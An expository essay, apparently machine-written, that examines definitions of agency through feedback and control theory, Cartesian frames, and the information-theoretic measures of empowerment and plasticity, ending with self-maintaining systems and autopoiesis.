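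The robot in the dark presumably fails the sensing condition, and it also fails the requirement that its actions affect its later perceptions. It still receives observations in a minimal sense, but they are identical black frames, and no movement it makes will change them. With a headlamp, the robot would meet both conditions, because it could switch the lamp on and see.

Franklin and Graesser accept that thermostats and bacteria satisfy their definition. They put the thermostat at the bottom of the range, with one or two senses, a single action and an absurdly simple control structure. They also concede that the class is probably too large to be useful, and suggest adding conditions such as learning or mobility for particular purposes. This is reasonable, since they had already said that any such definition must fail in borderline cases. But it means that requiring actions to affect later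 perceptions can separate thermostats from payroll programs, while other conditions are needed to distinguish thermostats from people.

### Behaviour as the control of input

The link from actions back to perceptions has a much larger role in cybernetics, which Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) described as a theory of machines that deals with ways of behaving rather than things. William Powers, who applied control theory to psychology, went further in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978), arguing that control systems control their input and not their output.

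A thermostat, for example, holds its own temperature reading steady. If it is set to 20 degrees and someone puts a table lamp next to it that adds five degrees to the reading, it will keep the reading at about 20 and the room at about 15. It heats the room properly only if the reading depends on the room alone. Designers take care to ensure this, so the owner of a well-placed thermostat can easily think that it controls the room.

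Powers thought that animals work in the same way. Suppose a rat has to press a lever a fixed number of times for each pellet of food. If the rat varies its pressing to keep its rate of eating steady, it should press more when each pellet requires more presses. A rat that eats two pellets a minute will press 20 times a minute when a pellet takes ten presses and 40 times when it takes twenty. If an experimenter drops one free pellet a minute into the dish, a rat on the ten-press schedule should slow down to ten presses a minute, and with two free pellets a minute it should stop. Powers reports that experiments confirm both the speeding up and the stopping.

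Powers summed this up in a 1973 essay, reprinted in *Living Control Systems* (1989), as "To behave is to control perception." By "perception" he meant the signal that a sensor supplies, so his claim requires much less of perception than Burge would. The essay also explains how to test whether a system controls something by pushing on it and seeing whether it moves less than physics predicts. If a soldier at attention were not holding his arm down, a sideways force of one kilogram would lift it by about 30 degrees. If it moves by only one degree, he is resisting the push, and the position of his arm is one of the things he controls.

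Such a test is necessary because watching responses to stimuli can mislead. Powers describes a bird with fixed eyes that turns its head to follow a bug. An observer who plots the angle of the head against the position of the bug gets a straight line, and may mistake it for a law about the bird's nervous system. The line reflects only geometry, because a bird that keeps the bug's image in one place on its retina must turn its head exactly as far as the bug moves, whatever its nerves are like.

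How strongly a system resists disturbances depends on its loop gain, which is the change in output per unit change in input multiplied by the change in input per unit change in output. A system with negative gain opposes disturbances, while one with positive gain amplifies them. In Powers's experiments, people used a stick to hold a bar of light in position on a screen. Their typical minimum gain was about −30, which let through only about 3 per cent of a disturbance. A gain of zero means that the system doesn't respond to its input or that its output doesn't affect its input. Powers believed that nobody could show this effect of output on input to be missing in a living organism "in any normal circumstance".

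Even if Powers was right about organisms, a feature they all share need not be what makes them agents. Every animal has a weight, for example. His claim supports Franklin and Graesser only if control of input explains what is special about behaviour. On this point he went beyond the evidence from rats and soldiers, writing that an organism's inputs contain all the consequences of its actions that can matter to it. The woman who makes a will cares about what happens to her children after she dies, which she will never sense. A follower of Powers could reply that she controls the sight of a signed document and her own belief that the children are safe. But she would presumably refuse a drug that gave her the same belief and left the children with nothing.

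Flint reaches a similar position from a different starting point in the forum essay *Feedback is central to agency*. He describes an agent as a device that creates a feedback loop between the world and itself, and so brings the whole system towards some target in a wide variety of environments. The loop isn't necessary for a single environment. If engineers know exactly where a car starts, where it must go and that the road will be empty, they can program every turn in advance. If there are other vehicles in unknown positions, the car needs sensors and has to adapt.

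The essay also warns against building too much intelligence into the definition of an agent. A driverless car today simulates the next few seconds under many possible plans and picks one. As far as anyone knows, a tree runs no such search, yet it adapts more robustly than any machine people have built. It grows less where something blocks the light, replaces lost limbs, and moves its roots when the water moves.

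The argument about the car is incomplete, though, because the unknown positions of other vehicles are a reason to sense those vehicles but not yet a reason to sense what the car itself has done. On a short hill, the blindfolded driver with a passenger to warn him managed without sensing what his own car had done.

### A regulator that never checks its result

Some heating systems have no indoor thermostat. A sensor on an outside wall measures the outdoor temperature, and the controller runs the boiler harder when it is colder. Heating the house has a negligible effect on the sensor's reading, so this system has a relevance link but no return link. It is a feedforward controller, like the blindfolded driver.

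To compare it with a thermostat, let y be the number of degrees by which the room is too cold. Suppose that three things add up to it:

y = u + w + d.

Here w is the cooling that the weather causes, which the outdoor sensor measures in advance. The cooling from an open window, which nobody has foreseen, is d. The controller contributes u, which is negative when the boiler heats. The outdoor controller simply cancels the weather by setting u = −w, which leaves y = d. A thermostat that can vary the heat sets u = −gy, where g is the strength of its reaction to each degree of error. Putting this into the first equation and solving for y gives

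y = (w + d)/(1 + g).

When the weather cools the room by 10 degrees and g is 9, the room stays too cold by the number of degrees shown in the table, measured once the temperature has settled. The last row is for a controller with both sensors, which sets u = −w − gy.

| | Window ajar (d = 1) | Window wide open (d = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoor sensor only | 1 | 5 |
| Room sensor only | 1.1 | 1.5 |
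| Both | 0.1 | 0.5 |

With the window ajar, the controller that never senses the room does slightly better than the one that does. This holds as long as d is less than w/g, which is about 1.1 degrees here. With the window wide open, the controller that never senses the room does much worse, because it cannot detect the effect on the room.

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) calls regulation by error, which the thermostat uses, "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method" because it can never be perfect. If the room were at exactly the right temperature, y would be zero and the thermostat would contribute nothing, so the weather would cool the room. Some error has to remain to keep the heat on. A regulator that senses the causes of disturbance is not limited in this way.

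In Conant and Ashby's example, an error-controlled centre in a cow's brain makes her produce more heat only after her blood has cooled. But if someone drives ice-cold air past her, her brain temperature rises without falling first, because the nerves in her skin have already detected the cold. Conant and Ashby regarded the error-controlled reflex as a backup, and thought that higher organisms had evolved to rely more and more on sensing the causes of such changes.

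Their verdict on error control is too harsh as general advice. The outdoor controller cancels the effect of the weather exactly only if it is set for how much each degree drop outdoors cools this particular house. If it cancels only nine tenths of the effect, the room with the window ajar will be 2 degrees too cold instead of 1, and the thermostat does better. Stevens (2007), in *Control Systems*, lists other disturbances an engineer has to expect, including wear, ageing, noise inside the equipment and gusts of wind that push the dish of a radio telescope out of position. No designer can put a sensor on every one of them, but a sensor on the outcome registers their combined effect. Somebody also had to adjust the outdoor controller to the house, probably after noticing that it was cold indoors. Like Dretske's bird, the controller may owe its success to a return link that it no longer has.

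The two controllers do the same job in the same house, but Franklin and Graesser's definition counts only the thermostat as an agent, even on days when the outdoor controller heats better. They could answer that "agent" was never meant as a mark of quality. That is fair, but then they can't defend the requirement by saying that a system needs feedback from its actions to pursue a goal successfully. It needs feedback to deal with what neither it nor its designer foresaw. Anyone who values agents for coping with unfamiliar conditions, as Flint does, therefore has good reason to care about feedback, but unfamiliarity is a matter of degree.

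### No agent observes what it controls

The thermostat's equation has a puzzling feature. The action u depends on y, and y depends on u, as though the thermostat could respond to the very temperature it was in the middle of producing. Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proved a result that shows what is wrong with taking this literally. Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, represents a choice as a table. Each row is a way the agent can choose to be, each column is a way the environment can be, and each cell is the world that results. Here is the table for someone who knows the weather before deciding about an umbrella:

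| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Take it** | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| **Leave it** | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| **Take it only in rain** | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| **Take it only in sun** | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

A fact is controllable if some row makes it true in every column and another makes it false in every column. The first two rows make carrying an umbrella controllable, but whether it rains is not controllable.

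Observing a fact means being able to respond to it. A fact is observable if, for any two rows, the agent has a row that matches the first wherever the fact is true and the second wherever it is false. Rain is observable in this table because of the third and fourth rows. Without them, the table describes someone who has to decide without looking outside, and rain is no longer observable.

Garrabrant's theorem says that no fact is both controllable and observable, as long as there is at least one column. If carrying the umbrella were both, the agent would have a row for the contrary policy "if I am carrying it, leave it; if I am not carrying it, take it". In any weather, if this row produced a world with the umbrella, that world would have to match the result of "leave it", which is a world without the umbrella. If the row produced a world without the umbrella, that world would have to match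 the result of "take it", which is a world with the umbrella. Neither is possible, so no such row exists. The same argument works for any fact that the agent could both ensure and prevent.

"Observe" has an unusual meaning in this framework. An agent with only one row counts as observing everything because it never has two options to choose between, which *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, the first of a series of forum posts on the theory, acknowledges is counter-intuitive. Still, the theorem rules out one interpretation of perceiving and acting in the same space, in which an agent both responds to a fact and decides it in a single choice. The fact it responds to must already be settled as far as that choice is concerned. A thermostat, for example, responds to the temperature at nine o'clock and affects the temperature at five past, which is why Franklin and Graesser needed the words "in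 the future" in their definition.

The proof relies on a contrary policy that no thermostat follows. Under the thermostat's own rule, action and outcome agree. In the example with the window ajar, it responds to a temperature 1.1 degrees too low with 9.9 degrees of heating, which leaves the room 1.1 degrees too cold. *Time in Cartesian Frames*, the last post in the series, suggests studying a weaker notion of observing that allows only some policies, such as continuous ones. But an agent that is free to respond in any way to what it observes needs a delay between observing and changing the outcome, and physical signals take time in any case.

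Putting the delay back into the thermostat's equation can make the thermostat unstable. Suppose that the controller reads the temperature once per step and then applies its rule in full. The boiler is off at first, so the room is 11 degrees too cold. The controller supplies 9 × 11 = 99 degrees of heating, and the room becomes 88 degrees too hot. The next correction makes it 803 degrees too cold, and the swings keep growing. Powers met this problem in his own analysis and solved it by letting the output move only part of the way at each step. If the controller supplies a tenth of the calculated change, the first correction is 9.9 degrees, and the room stays 1.1 degrees too cold from then on. If it supplies a fifth, the temperature swings back and forth forever. So the stronger a loop with a delay is, the more gradually it has to correct. It also can't start correcting a disturbance until the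 whole disturbance has taken effect, just as the cow's blood has to cool first.

*Time in Cartesian Frames* uses a small game to represent an agent that acts more than once. Yosef and Zoe jointly write a three-digit binary number, with Yosef choosing the first and third digits and Zoe the second. Over the whole game, Yosef can't observe Zoe's digit in the technical sense, because his first choice can't depend on it. After he has made that choice, he can observe her digit. The post proves that, in general, the set of facts an agent can control never grows over time, and the set it can observe never shrinks.

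Yosef has a return link in the game if Zoe's choice depends on his. If she copies his first digit, what he writes determines what he sees next, and he can use that to choose his third digit. If she always writes 0, he has no influence on the digit he sees. Yosef makes the same moves in both cases, and whether he has a return link depends on Zoe.

### Last acts and one-shot acts

Yosef's third digit ends the game, so he makes no later observation that it could affect. If every action had to affect a later observation, writing this digit would not be the act of an agent, and neither would anyone's last act before dying. Franklin and Graesser can avoid this result by applying the requirement to the agent as a whole. The formal version of the return link already does this, and Yosef meets it if Zoe takes his first digit into account.

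The requirement excludes a system that acts only once and perceives nothing afterward. In many fire sprinklers, a small glass bulb holds the valve shut. When the air gets hot enough, the bulb bursts and releases the water. The bulb is also the part that senses heat, so the sprinkler can't make any later observations for its action to affect. Other sprinklers close when the air cools and reopen if the fire returns. Under the requirement, these may be agents but glass-bulb sprinklers can't be, even if a single burst of water from either kind would have put out the fire.

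The requirement seems harder to justify for a person who acts only once. Conant and Ashby's example of a typical act of regulation is a hunter firing at a pheasant that flies past. He has to allow for the bird's angle, his own posture, the wind and the light, and he can't correct the shot after firing. He will see whether the bird falls, so his action affects what he later perceives, but too late to help with this shot. What he sees may help him with the next one. If he never hunts again, it has no effect on his shooting, and it seems strange that it should determine whether he was an agent when he pulled the trigger.

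One response is to drop the requirement. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021), a paper on the same theory, starts from the assumption that an agent "can freely choose". On that assumption, someone who makes a single choice and never learns how it turned out still counts as an agent. But the tables are as permissive as Russell and Norvig's definition. Swapping the rows and columns of the umbrella table gives an equally good table in which the weather is the agent and chooses between rain and sun. The theory describes an agent's options once somebody has decided what to treat as the agent.

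### "Normally" and "could"

Franklin and Graesser hedge the requirement with two words that give different results. They say that the payroll program's output would not *normally* affect what it senses later, and that an agent's current actions *may* affect its later sensing.

If "may" means that the output affects the input in some possible situation, the requirement excludes almost nothing. An installer could have mounted the street lamp so that its light fell on its own sensor, and somebody could connect the payroll program's printer to its input file. "Normally" is stricter and handles accidents well. A thermostat remains an agent when the boiler breaks down, because it normally affects the room. By the same reasoning, a robot that normally works in a bright factory should remain an agent during a power cut, but Franklin and Graesser say that it isn't one in an environment without light.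 They would have to treat the power cut as a change of environment and explain why a broken boiler isn't one too.

A better version of "could" holds the surroundings fixed and varies only the action, as the formal definition of the return link does. It requires no judgement about what is normal. Under this version, the shielded street lamp fails the requirement and Frankfurt's coasting driver meets it. The robot with a headlamp also meets it in the dark, even if it never uses the lamp.

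However, the payroll program that Franklin and Graesser wanted to exclude meets this requirement in an office with actual employees. If the program prints a payslip that is £500 short, somebody complains and a clerk enters a correction, which the program reads next month. If it pays generously for overtime, people may work more overtime, and the hours in the file go up. Changing the program's output while leaving the office as it is would change its later input, through the people it pays.

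Franklin and Graesser have another way to exclude the payroll program. Before stating their definition, they say that none of their example agents needs another entity to feed it input or to interpret and use its output. The payroll program needs a clerk to enter its input and employees to use its output. But if this condition is what excludes the program, the requirement that actions affect later perceptions isn't needed to exclude it. The condition would also exclude Poole and Mackworth's diagnostic system, which depends on a doctor for both input and output even when it can order tests.

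The remaining option is to say that the payroll program's influence on its own input is too small or too indirect to count, which is probably what "normally" was meant to express. The requirement then depends on how much influence is enough. One could try to measure this in bits, for example as empowerment, but a thermostat might also score low because it has only two actions.

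## Measuring how far actions and observations depend on each other

To say that the payroll program affects its own input too little to count as an agent, we need a way to measure how much a system affects what it later observes. Information theory, which Claude Shannon developed to study the transmission of messages, provides one. We can treat an agent's actions as messages sent down a line and its later observations as what arrives at the other end, and measure how many bits get through. We can also measure the reverse, how much an agent's observations affect its actions.

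### From association to influence

Suppose a device tosses a fair coin to decide whether to send a lamp the signal "on" or "off", then takes a reading from a light sensor. One time in ten, the reading is the reverse of the signal. An observer can only guess at the reading unless they know the signal, in which case they can predict the reading with 90 per cent confidence.

Information theory measures the difference in bits. If one answer to a yes-or-no question has probability p, the uncertainty about the answer, or entropy, is

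H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

This comes to 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0.469 bits when p is 0.1. Learning the signal therefore removes 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of uncertainty about the reading. This amount is the mutual information between action and observation:

I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O | A).

The signal and the reading each remove the same amount of uncertainty about the other, so their mutual information can't show which of the two affects the other. The shielded street lamp's signals have high mutual information with its later readings, even though the lamp never affects its sensor.

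Directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990, takes account of the order of events. At each step it counts only what the actions so far add to a prediction of the next observation, for someone who already knows all the earlier observations. Over n rounds, in each of which the action comes first, the sum is

I(A → O) = Σ I(A₁…Aᵢ ; Oᵢ | O₁…Oᵢ₋₁), for i from 1 to n.

For the street lamp this is zero. The lamp computes its signal from earlier readings, so the signal adds no information to those readings. The result is reliable only if the signal and the next reading have no hidden connection. For example, if the lamp also used a second sensor that detected approaching clouds, and that sensor wasn't counted among its observations, the signal would help predict the next reading without affecting it.

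Information also flows from observations to actions. The corresponding sum is

I(O → A) = Σ I(O₁…Oᵢ₋₁ ; Aᵢ | A₁…Aᵢ₋₁), for i from 2 to n.

The two directed quantities always add up to the mutual information between the whole sequence of actions and the whole sequence of observations. Massey proved this conservation law with Peter Massey in 2005. It lets us fully divide any association between what an agent does and what it observes into two parts, as long as the agent and its environment are connected only through those actions and observations.

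### Empowerment

In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) wanted to measure how well placed an organism is in a way that would apply to any species. Sugar is good for a bacterium, social rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person, and they argued that all three give their owner more options. Counting the available actions is not enough to measure these options, because different actions can have the same result.

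Whether two results are the same depends on who is observing. Someone who turns a page with her left hand instead of her right reaches the same page but sees and feels a different hand moving. A neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but if the patient never perceives any consequence, he will never know that he has this control. Klyubin and colleagues therefore decided to count only the differences that an agent's actions make to its own sensors. They defined empowerment as the most information that a sequence of n actions can carry into the sensor reading that follows it:

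𝔈 = max I(A₁…Aₙ ; Oₙ),

where the maximum is over all the ways of choosing the sequence. Engineers call such a maximum the capacity of a channel.

Empowerment is zero if the agent has no control over what it senses. It is above zero exactly when two sequences of actions give different probabilities for the later sensor reading, so it measures the return link from actions to observations. An agent with good sensors and effective actions still has no empowerment if its actions don't affect what its sensors detect. *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (Capdepuy, 2010), a doctoral thesis on the measure, gives the example of an agent that can see but can only make sounds.

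Capdepuy also considers a world of three tiles in a row, where an agent can step left, step right or stay put. From the middle tile, the three actions lead to three different tiles, so the agent's empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. At either end, one step runs into the wall and has the same result as staying, so there are two possible outcomes and empowerment is 1 bit. If the agent is at one of the ends but doesn't know which, its empowerment falls to 0.58 bits because it can't tell which step will run into the wall.

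In a more extreme case, an agent has no empowerment until it knows the current state of its environment. One example is a push button that toggles a stairwell light. If someone has no idea whether the light is on, pressing the button doesn't make it any likelier that she will find it on afterwards. If she knows, she can choose either outcome, and her empowerment is 1 bit. What she senses beforehand is relevant to what pressing will do, so the relevance link determines how much she can use the return link.

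Klyubin's original formula assumes that the agent settles on its whole sequence of actions in advance. Capdepuy extended it to agents that respond to observations along the way, by replacing mutual information with directed information:

𝔈 = max I(A → O),

where the maximum is now over policies. The replacement is necessary because an agent that reacts to what it observes creates an association between its observations and its actions. Mutual information would count this reaction as if it were influence on the observations.

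Both formulas describe what an agent could do. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, stresses that the measure ignores how the agent behaves. Someone who never touches the button in the stairwell has as much empowerment as someone who presses it repeatedly.

### Plasticity

Two decades after Klyubin and colleagues introduced empowerment, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, proposed a companion measure for the other direction. They define an agent's plasticity as the most information that its observations can carry into its later actions:

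𝔓 = max I(O → A),

where the agent is fixed and the maximum is over a chosen set of environments. If the set contains only one environment, plasticity is simply the information that flows from observations to actions in that environment.

An agent has plasticity above zero if and only if, at some step, its observations make its action easier to predict than its past actions alone would. Agents that always do the same thing have zero plasticity, and so do agents whose behaviour depends only on how much time has passed, such as a heating timer. An agent can be highly plastic even if it follows a fixed rule, as long as the rule makes its actions depend on what it observes.

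Ordinary directed information starts at the first step and compares sequences of equal length. Abel and colleagues generalised it to any two stretches of time, so it can measure, for example, how much an agent's observations this morning affect its actions this afternoon. They proved that the conservation law still holds if we treat everything before the chosen stretches as known.

Their first main result is that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. In their framework, an agent is just a policy, which may involve chance, and an environment is the same kind of rule but outputs observations instead of actions. The short proof swaps the words "action" and "observation". This turns the agent into the environment and vice versa, and it turns information flowing from observations to actions (plasticity) into information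 flowing from actions to observations (empowerment).

Suppose Alice and Bob are playing poker, and each observes the other's actions. Any influence Alice can have on Bob is then also an influence Bob can receive from her. If Alice has more chips, she can make more different bets, which raises both her empowerment and how plastic Bob can be. It also follows that an agent, however responsive or capable, has no plasticity if it never observes anything informative, and no empowerment if its environment doesn't respond to its actions.

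### Two rounds with an unreliable sensor

The device with the lamp and the unreliable sensor shows how the quantities are related. It sends a signal, takes a reading, sends a second signal and takes a second reading. It chooses the first signal by tossing a coin, and each reading has a one in ten chance of being the reverse of the signal before it.

Suppose the second signal copies the first reading. The first signal still carries 0.531 bits into the first reading. The second signal adds nothing, because the first reading already determines it. Actions therefore carry 0.531 bits into observations.

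In the other direction, someone who knows only the first signal can predict the first reading, and hence the second signal, with 90 per cent confidence. That leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the second signal. Learning the reading removes all of it, so observations carry 0.469 bits into actions. This equals the entropy of the sensor's errors, because the errors are the only part of the reading that does not come from the device itself. The two flows add up to 1 bit, the mutual information between the two signals and the two readings.

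If the device tosses a coin for its second signal as well, that signal carries another 0.531 bits into the second reading, but the device no longer responds to anything. The table also includes a device that copies the reading half the time and tosses a coin the other half.

| How the device chooses its second signal | Bits from actions to observations | Bits from observations to actions | Total |
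|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the first reading | 0.531 | 0.469 | 1 |
| Copies it half the time, otherwise tosses a coin | 0.943 | 0.070 | 1.013 |
| Tosses a coin | 1.062 | 0 | 1.062 |

Suppose somebody points the sensor at a neighbour's lamp, which the signals don't affect. The first figure falls to 0 however the device behaves, because there is no return link. The second figure can still rise if the lamp is as likely to be on as off, since a device that copies its reading then has 1 bit flowing from observations to actions, more than twice as much as before. This device is more responsive to its surroundings than any in the table, even though it has no effect on what it senses.

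The table gives the actual flows for three policies. The device's empowerment in Capdepuy's sense is the maximum flow over all policies, so it is 1.062 bits in every row. Tossing a coin both times achieves this maximum.

As the device responds more to what it observes, its actions carry less information into its observations. Abel and colleagues' second main result is a general limit of this kind. For one agent in one environment, and for the same two stretches of time, the flows in the two directions cannot add up to more than

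m = min{(b − a) log |𝒪|, (d − c) log |𝒜|},

where the stretches run from step a to step b and from step c to step d, and |𝒪| and |𝒜| are the numbers of possible observations and actions. As printed, the formula counts one step too few, because a stretch from step 1 to step 2 includes two steps and not one. It would allow the device a total of 1 bit, and two rows of the table exceed that. With b − a + 1 and d − c + 1 in their place, the limit is 2 bits, and the table is consistent with it.

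Abel and colleagues conclude that an agent can't maximise both plasticity and empowerment at once, and that its plasticity strictly determines how much empowerment it can achieve. The first conclusion follows from the theorem, but the second is too strong. A limit on the total constrains an agent only when the agent is near that limit, and the devices in the table are well below theirs. The limit also applies only to actual flows, so the woman in the stairwell can have 1 bit of empowerment in Capdepuy's sense while she responds fully to whether the light is on.

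Abel and colleagues illustrate the tension with an imaginary mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At the left end the lever does nothing and the light goes on and off at random, while at the right end the lever controls the light completely. The mouse can learn most about the random process behind the lights at the left end and nothing about it at the right end. But the mouse can walk from one end to the other, and they accept that an agent may alternate between periods of high plasticity and high empowerment, so the trade-off concerns what an agent can do at one time.

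### An agent that seeks plasticity

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to choose actions that lead to high payoffs. Many of its methods rely on a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a situation as the immediate payoff plus the value of whatever situation comes next. Researchers already had Bellman equations for empowerment. In September 2026, Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, derived one for plasticity:

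V(s, a) = max E[ log( π(a′ | s, a, s′) / q(a′ | s, a) ) + γV(s′, a′) ],

where the maximum is over policies π. Here s and a are the previous state and action, s′ is the new state, which the agent observes, and a′ is its response. The probability of this response is π for someone who has seen the new state and q for someone who hasn't. The payoff is therefore high when seeing the new state makes the response much easier to predict. The factor γ, which is between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later payoffs.

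Lucas and Precup proved that the equation has a single solution, which a computer can find by repeatedly updating its estimates. They also proved that there is always a policy without randomness that achieves the maximum. This makes the search easier, but the number of policies to compare still grows very quickly with the number of states.

In the smallest test, a world with two states and two actions, the algorithm settled on a policy that always takes one action in the first state and the other in the second. This policy had about 0.92 bits of plasticity, out of a possible 1, and 0 bits of empowerment. Another test used a grid with two rooms. The agent could move freely in one room, but it headed for the other, where every action moved it to a random square.

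This makes sense because the agent in the random room keeps receiving observations it could not have predicted. Under the equation, it gains plasticity by responding differently to different observations, even though its responses don't affect where it goes next. Plasticity therefore does not measure learning. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) makes a similar point and recommends reporting plasticity together with a measure of how much the agent has changed. Abel and colleagues suggest another option: measuring the influence of observations on an agent's memory or policy instead of its actions.

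Lucas and Precup call their work preliminary. They found that policies with the same value under their equation could differ in total plasticity, so the equation doesn't maximise exactly the quantity that Abel and colleagues defined.

### Both above zero

Abel and colleagues speculate that a system with inputs and outputs is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. They leave a full analysis to later work. The proposal resembles Franklin and Graesser's requirement that actions affect later perceptions, but it also requires perceptions to affect later actions. Whether it gives sensible results depends on whether "empowerment" means the actual flow of information or the greatest possible flow.

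If the criterion for agency refers to the actual flow of information from actions to observations, ordinary thermostats are not agents. A thermostat computes its signal from its past readings by a fixed rule, so for someone who knows those readings, the signal adds nothing to a prediction of the next one. The directed information from actions to observations is therefore zero, even though the thermostat heats the room. The policy that Lucas and Precup's algorithm found had no empowerment for the same reason. A thermostat that occasionally chose at random whether to heat would be an agent, but it would control the temperature less well.

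The same problem arises if the woman in the stairwell always makes sure the light is on. She presses the button when the light is off and leaves it alone when it is on, so the light always ends up on, and what she then sees contains no information about whether she pressed the button. In the everyday sense she has complete control of the light. But Capdepuy is clear that empowerment measures the ability to make a difference to one's sensors, not the ability to keep a reading steady. Powers thought the purpose of behaviour was to keep a reading steady.

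Empowerment is therefore better understood as the greatest possible flow, but this requires specifying which policies are possible. If every policy counts, a thermostat with a jammed switch has as much empowerment as one that works, because a working policy in the same place would affect the same readings. Empowerment would then describe only the thermostat's position in the house. Abel and colleagues restrict the maximum to policies that a particular body or computer could carry out. This excludes the jammed thermostat, but a thermostat with a fixed rule can carry out only one policy, and it should presumably count. The most workable version again holds the surroundings fixed and varies only the signals the device can send.

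With that version, all four combinations occur.

| | Empowerment above zero | No empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| **Plasticity above zero** | Thermostat | Shielded street lamp |
| **No plasticity** | Heating timer with a thermometer it ignores | Shielded street lamp that is stuck on |

Only the thermostat is an agent under this proposal. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) describes abstract systems that show how independent sensing and influence can be. One observes a random number of n bits directly but can't affect anything, so it has perfect knowledge and no empowerment. Another never observes the number, but each of its 2ᵐ possible actions produces a different outcome unrelated to the number. It has m bits of empowerment and learns nothing about the number. The system with perfect knowledge would have plasticity only if it also acted on what it knows.

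Plasticity doesn't measure the relevance link either, because it measures only whether a policy uses its observations, whether or not they are worth using. The lottery player who copies licence plates has high plasticity, about 3.3 bits per digit if all ten digits are equally common, but no relevance link. The broken thermostat that never turns the boiler off has the link but no plasticity.

"Above zero" is also a very low threshold. If a sensor's reading matched the device's signal 51 per cent of the time instead of 50, the signal would carry about 0.0003 bits into the reading, and the device would have some empowerment. A heating controller with an outdoor sensor probably has some too, since a little warmth leaks through the walls. Raising the threshold would not sort the cases properly, because a thermostat that can only send "on" or "off" can never carry more than 1 bit per signal into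 its readings, while a payroll program can produce a great many different payslips and could easily exceed 1 bit through the complaints they cause.

Oddly, the definition also gives a robot zero plasticity when its surroundings are fully predictable. Suppose a robot feels its way through a maze whose walls never move, using sensors that never fail. Its past actions determine everything it has felt, so its observations add no information about what it will do next. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem puzzling, but reply that such an environment could not have been otherwise, so the agent has no alternatives to respond to. Taking the maximum over a hundred fixed mazes doesn't help, because the robot's plasticity is zero in each of them. To get a value above zero, we would have to treat the maze as drawn at random from the hundred. Whether the robot is an agent would then depend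 on whether we describe the maze as fixed or as drawn at random, which has nothing to do with how the robot finds its way.

### Rooms that qualify and goals that don't matter

In this framework, agents and environments are the same kind of thing, which is a problem for the proposed definition. If a thermostat has both plasticity and empowerment, then by Abel and colleagues' theorem the room has both too, because the thermostat's plasticity equals the room's empowerment and vice versa. So the room seems to be an agent whenever the thermostat is. Abel and colleagues do not list this inference among their results.

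The conclusion is acceptable when the environment is another poker player, but much less so when it is a room, because the definition was supposed to distinguish an agent from its surroundings. A defender could say that the room is an agent in a minimal sense, or that a system is an agent only relative to some point of view, as Abel and others have argued elsewhere. Another option is to add a condition that the thermostat meets and the room doesn't. Having a goal is an obvious candidate, since the thermostat has a target temperature and the room has none.

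Neither measure takes account of goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares empowerment with a measure of how likely a person would be to attain each of a range of goals if she pursued it. The paper proves that a person who can reliably attain many different goals must have a certain amount of empowerment, because her actions must make a difference to what happens. But a person can have a great deal of empowerment and still be unable to attain anything she might want.

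A lift shows how this can happen. If it has buttons for eight floors and a passenger can see where she arrives, it gives her log₂ 8, or 3 bits, of empowerment. If someone rewires it so that each button takes her to the floor above the one she chose, and the top button takes her to the bottom, she still has 3 bits, because each button still leads to a different floor. But she won't get to the floor she wants until she works out the wiring. A lift with a thousand buttons that all took her to the basement, but each turned the ceiling light a different colour, would give her almost 10 bits.

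Ruiz-Serra and colleagues consider AI assistants that try to give people more power, and show that an assistant that maximised a person's empowerment could prefer something like the lift with coloured lights to one that worked. They also ran simulations in randomly generated environments that excluded both kinds of bad design. Empowerment and the ability to attain goals were still correlated there, but the same state was best for the person by both measures only about half the time.

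## Self-maintenance, bodies and coupling to an environment

A thermostat has a goal, unlike the room around it, but somebody else chose that goal. If the owner turns the dial from 20 to 25, the thermostat works towards 25 instead, and it is no worse off if the house freezes, whereas a bacterium that fails to find food starves. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) use this difference to define an agent as a system that keeps itself in existence and regulates its interaction with its environment in ways that help it do so. A room doesn't keep itself in existence, so their definition avoids the result that the room is an agent whenever the thermostat is, but it also means that the thermostat isn't an agent.

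### Systems that produce themselves

The definition grew out of work by the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who asked in the early 1970s what all living cells have in common. Their answer was autopoiesis, or self-production. A cell is a network of chemical reactions that makes the molecules those reactions need, including the membrane that holds the network together.

Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, illustrates this with a protocell, a simple forerunner of the living cell. It runs on three reactions: A → B + W, B → C + M, and C + F → 2A. F is food that enters through the membrane, W is waste and M is a membrane molecule. Each molecule of A that goes through all three reactions uses one F and produces two A, one W and one M, so the network uses food to make more of itself and its membrane. If the network makes M too slowly, the membrane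 decays faster than it grows. If the membrane lets food in too fast, the cell bursts, and if it lets food in too slowly, the reactions run down.

Varela later generalised the idea beyond chemistry, calling a system autonomous if its processes depend on one another in the same circular way. Barandiaran and colleagues require each process in the network to depend on at least one other, to enable at least one other, and to tend to run down if isolated from the rest. The processes may be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity or social habits.

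Self-maintenance is not enough for agency. A thin layer of liquid heated from below eventually organises itself into rolling convection cells, which help keep the molecules moving in step, but the pattern vanishes when the heating stops. A tornado also sustains itself for a while and can destroy a town, but it can do nothing to keep itself going when the weather changes. Barandiaran therefore denies that convection cells or tornadoes are full agents.

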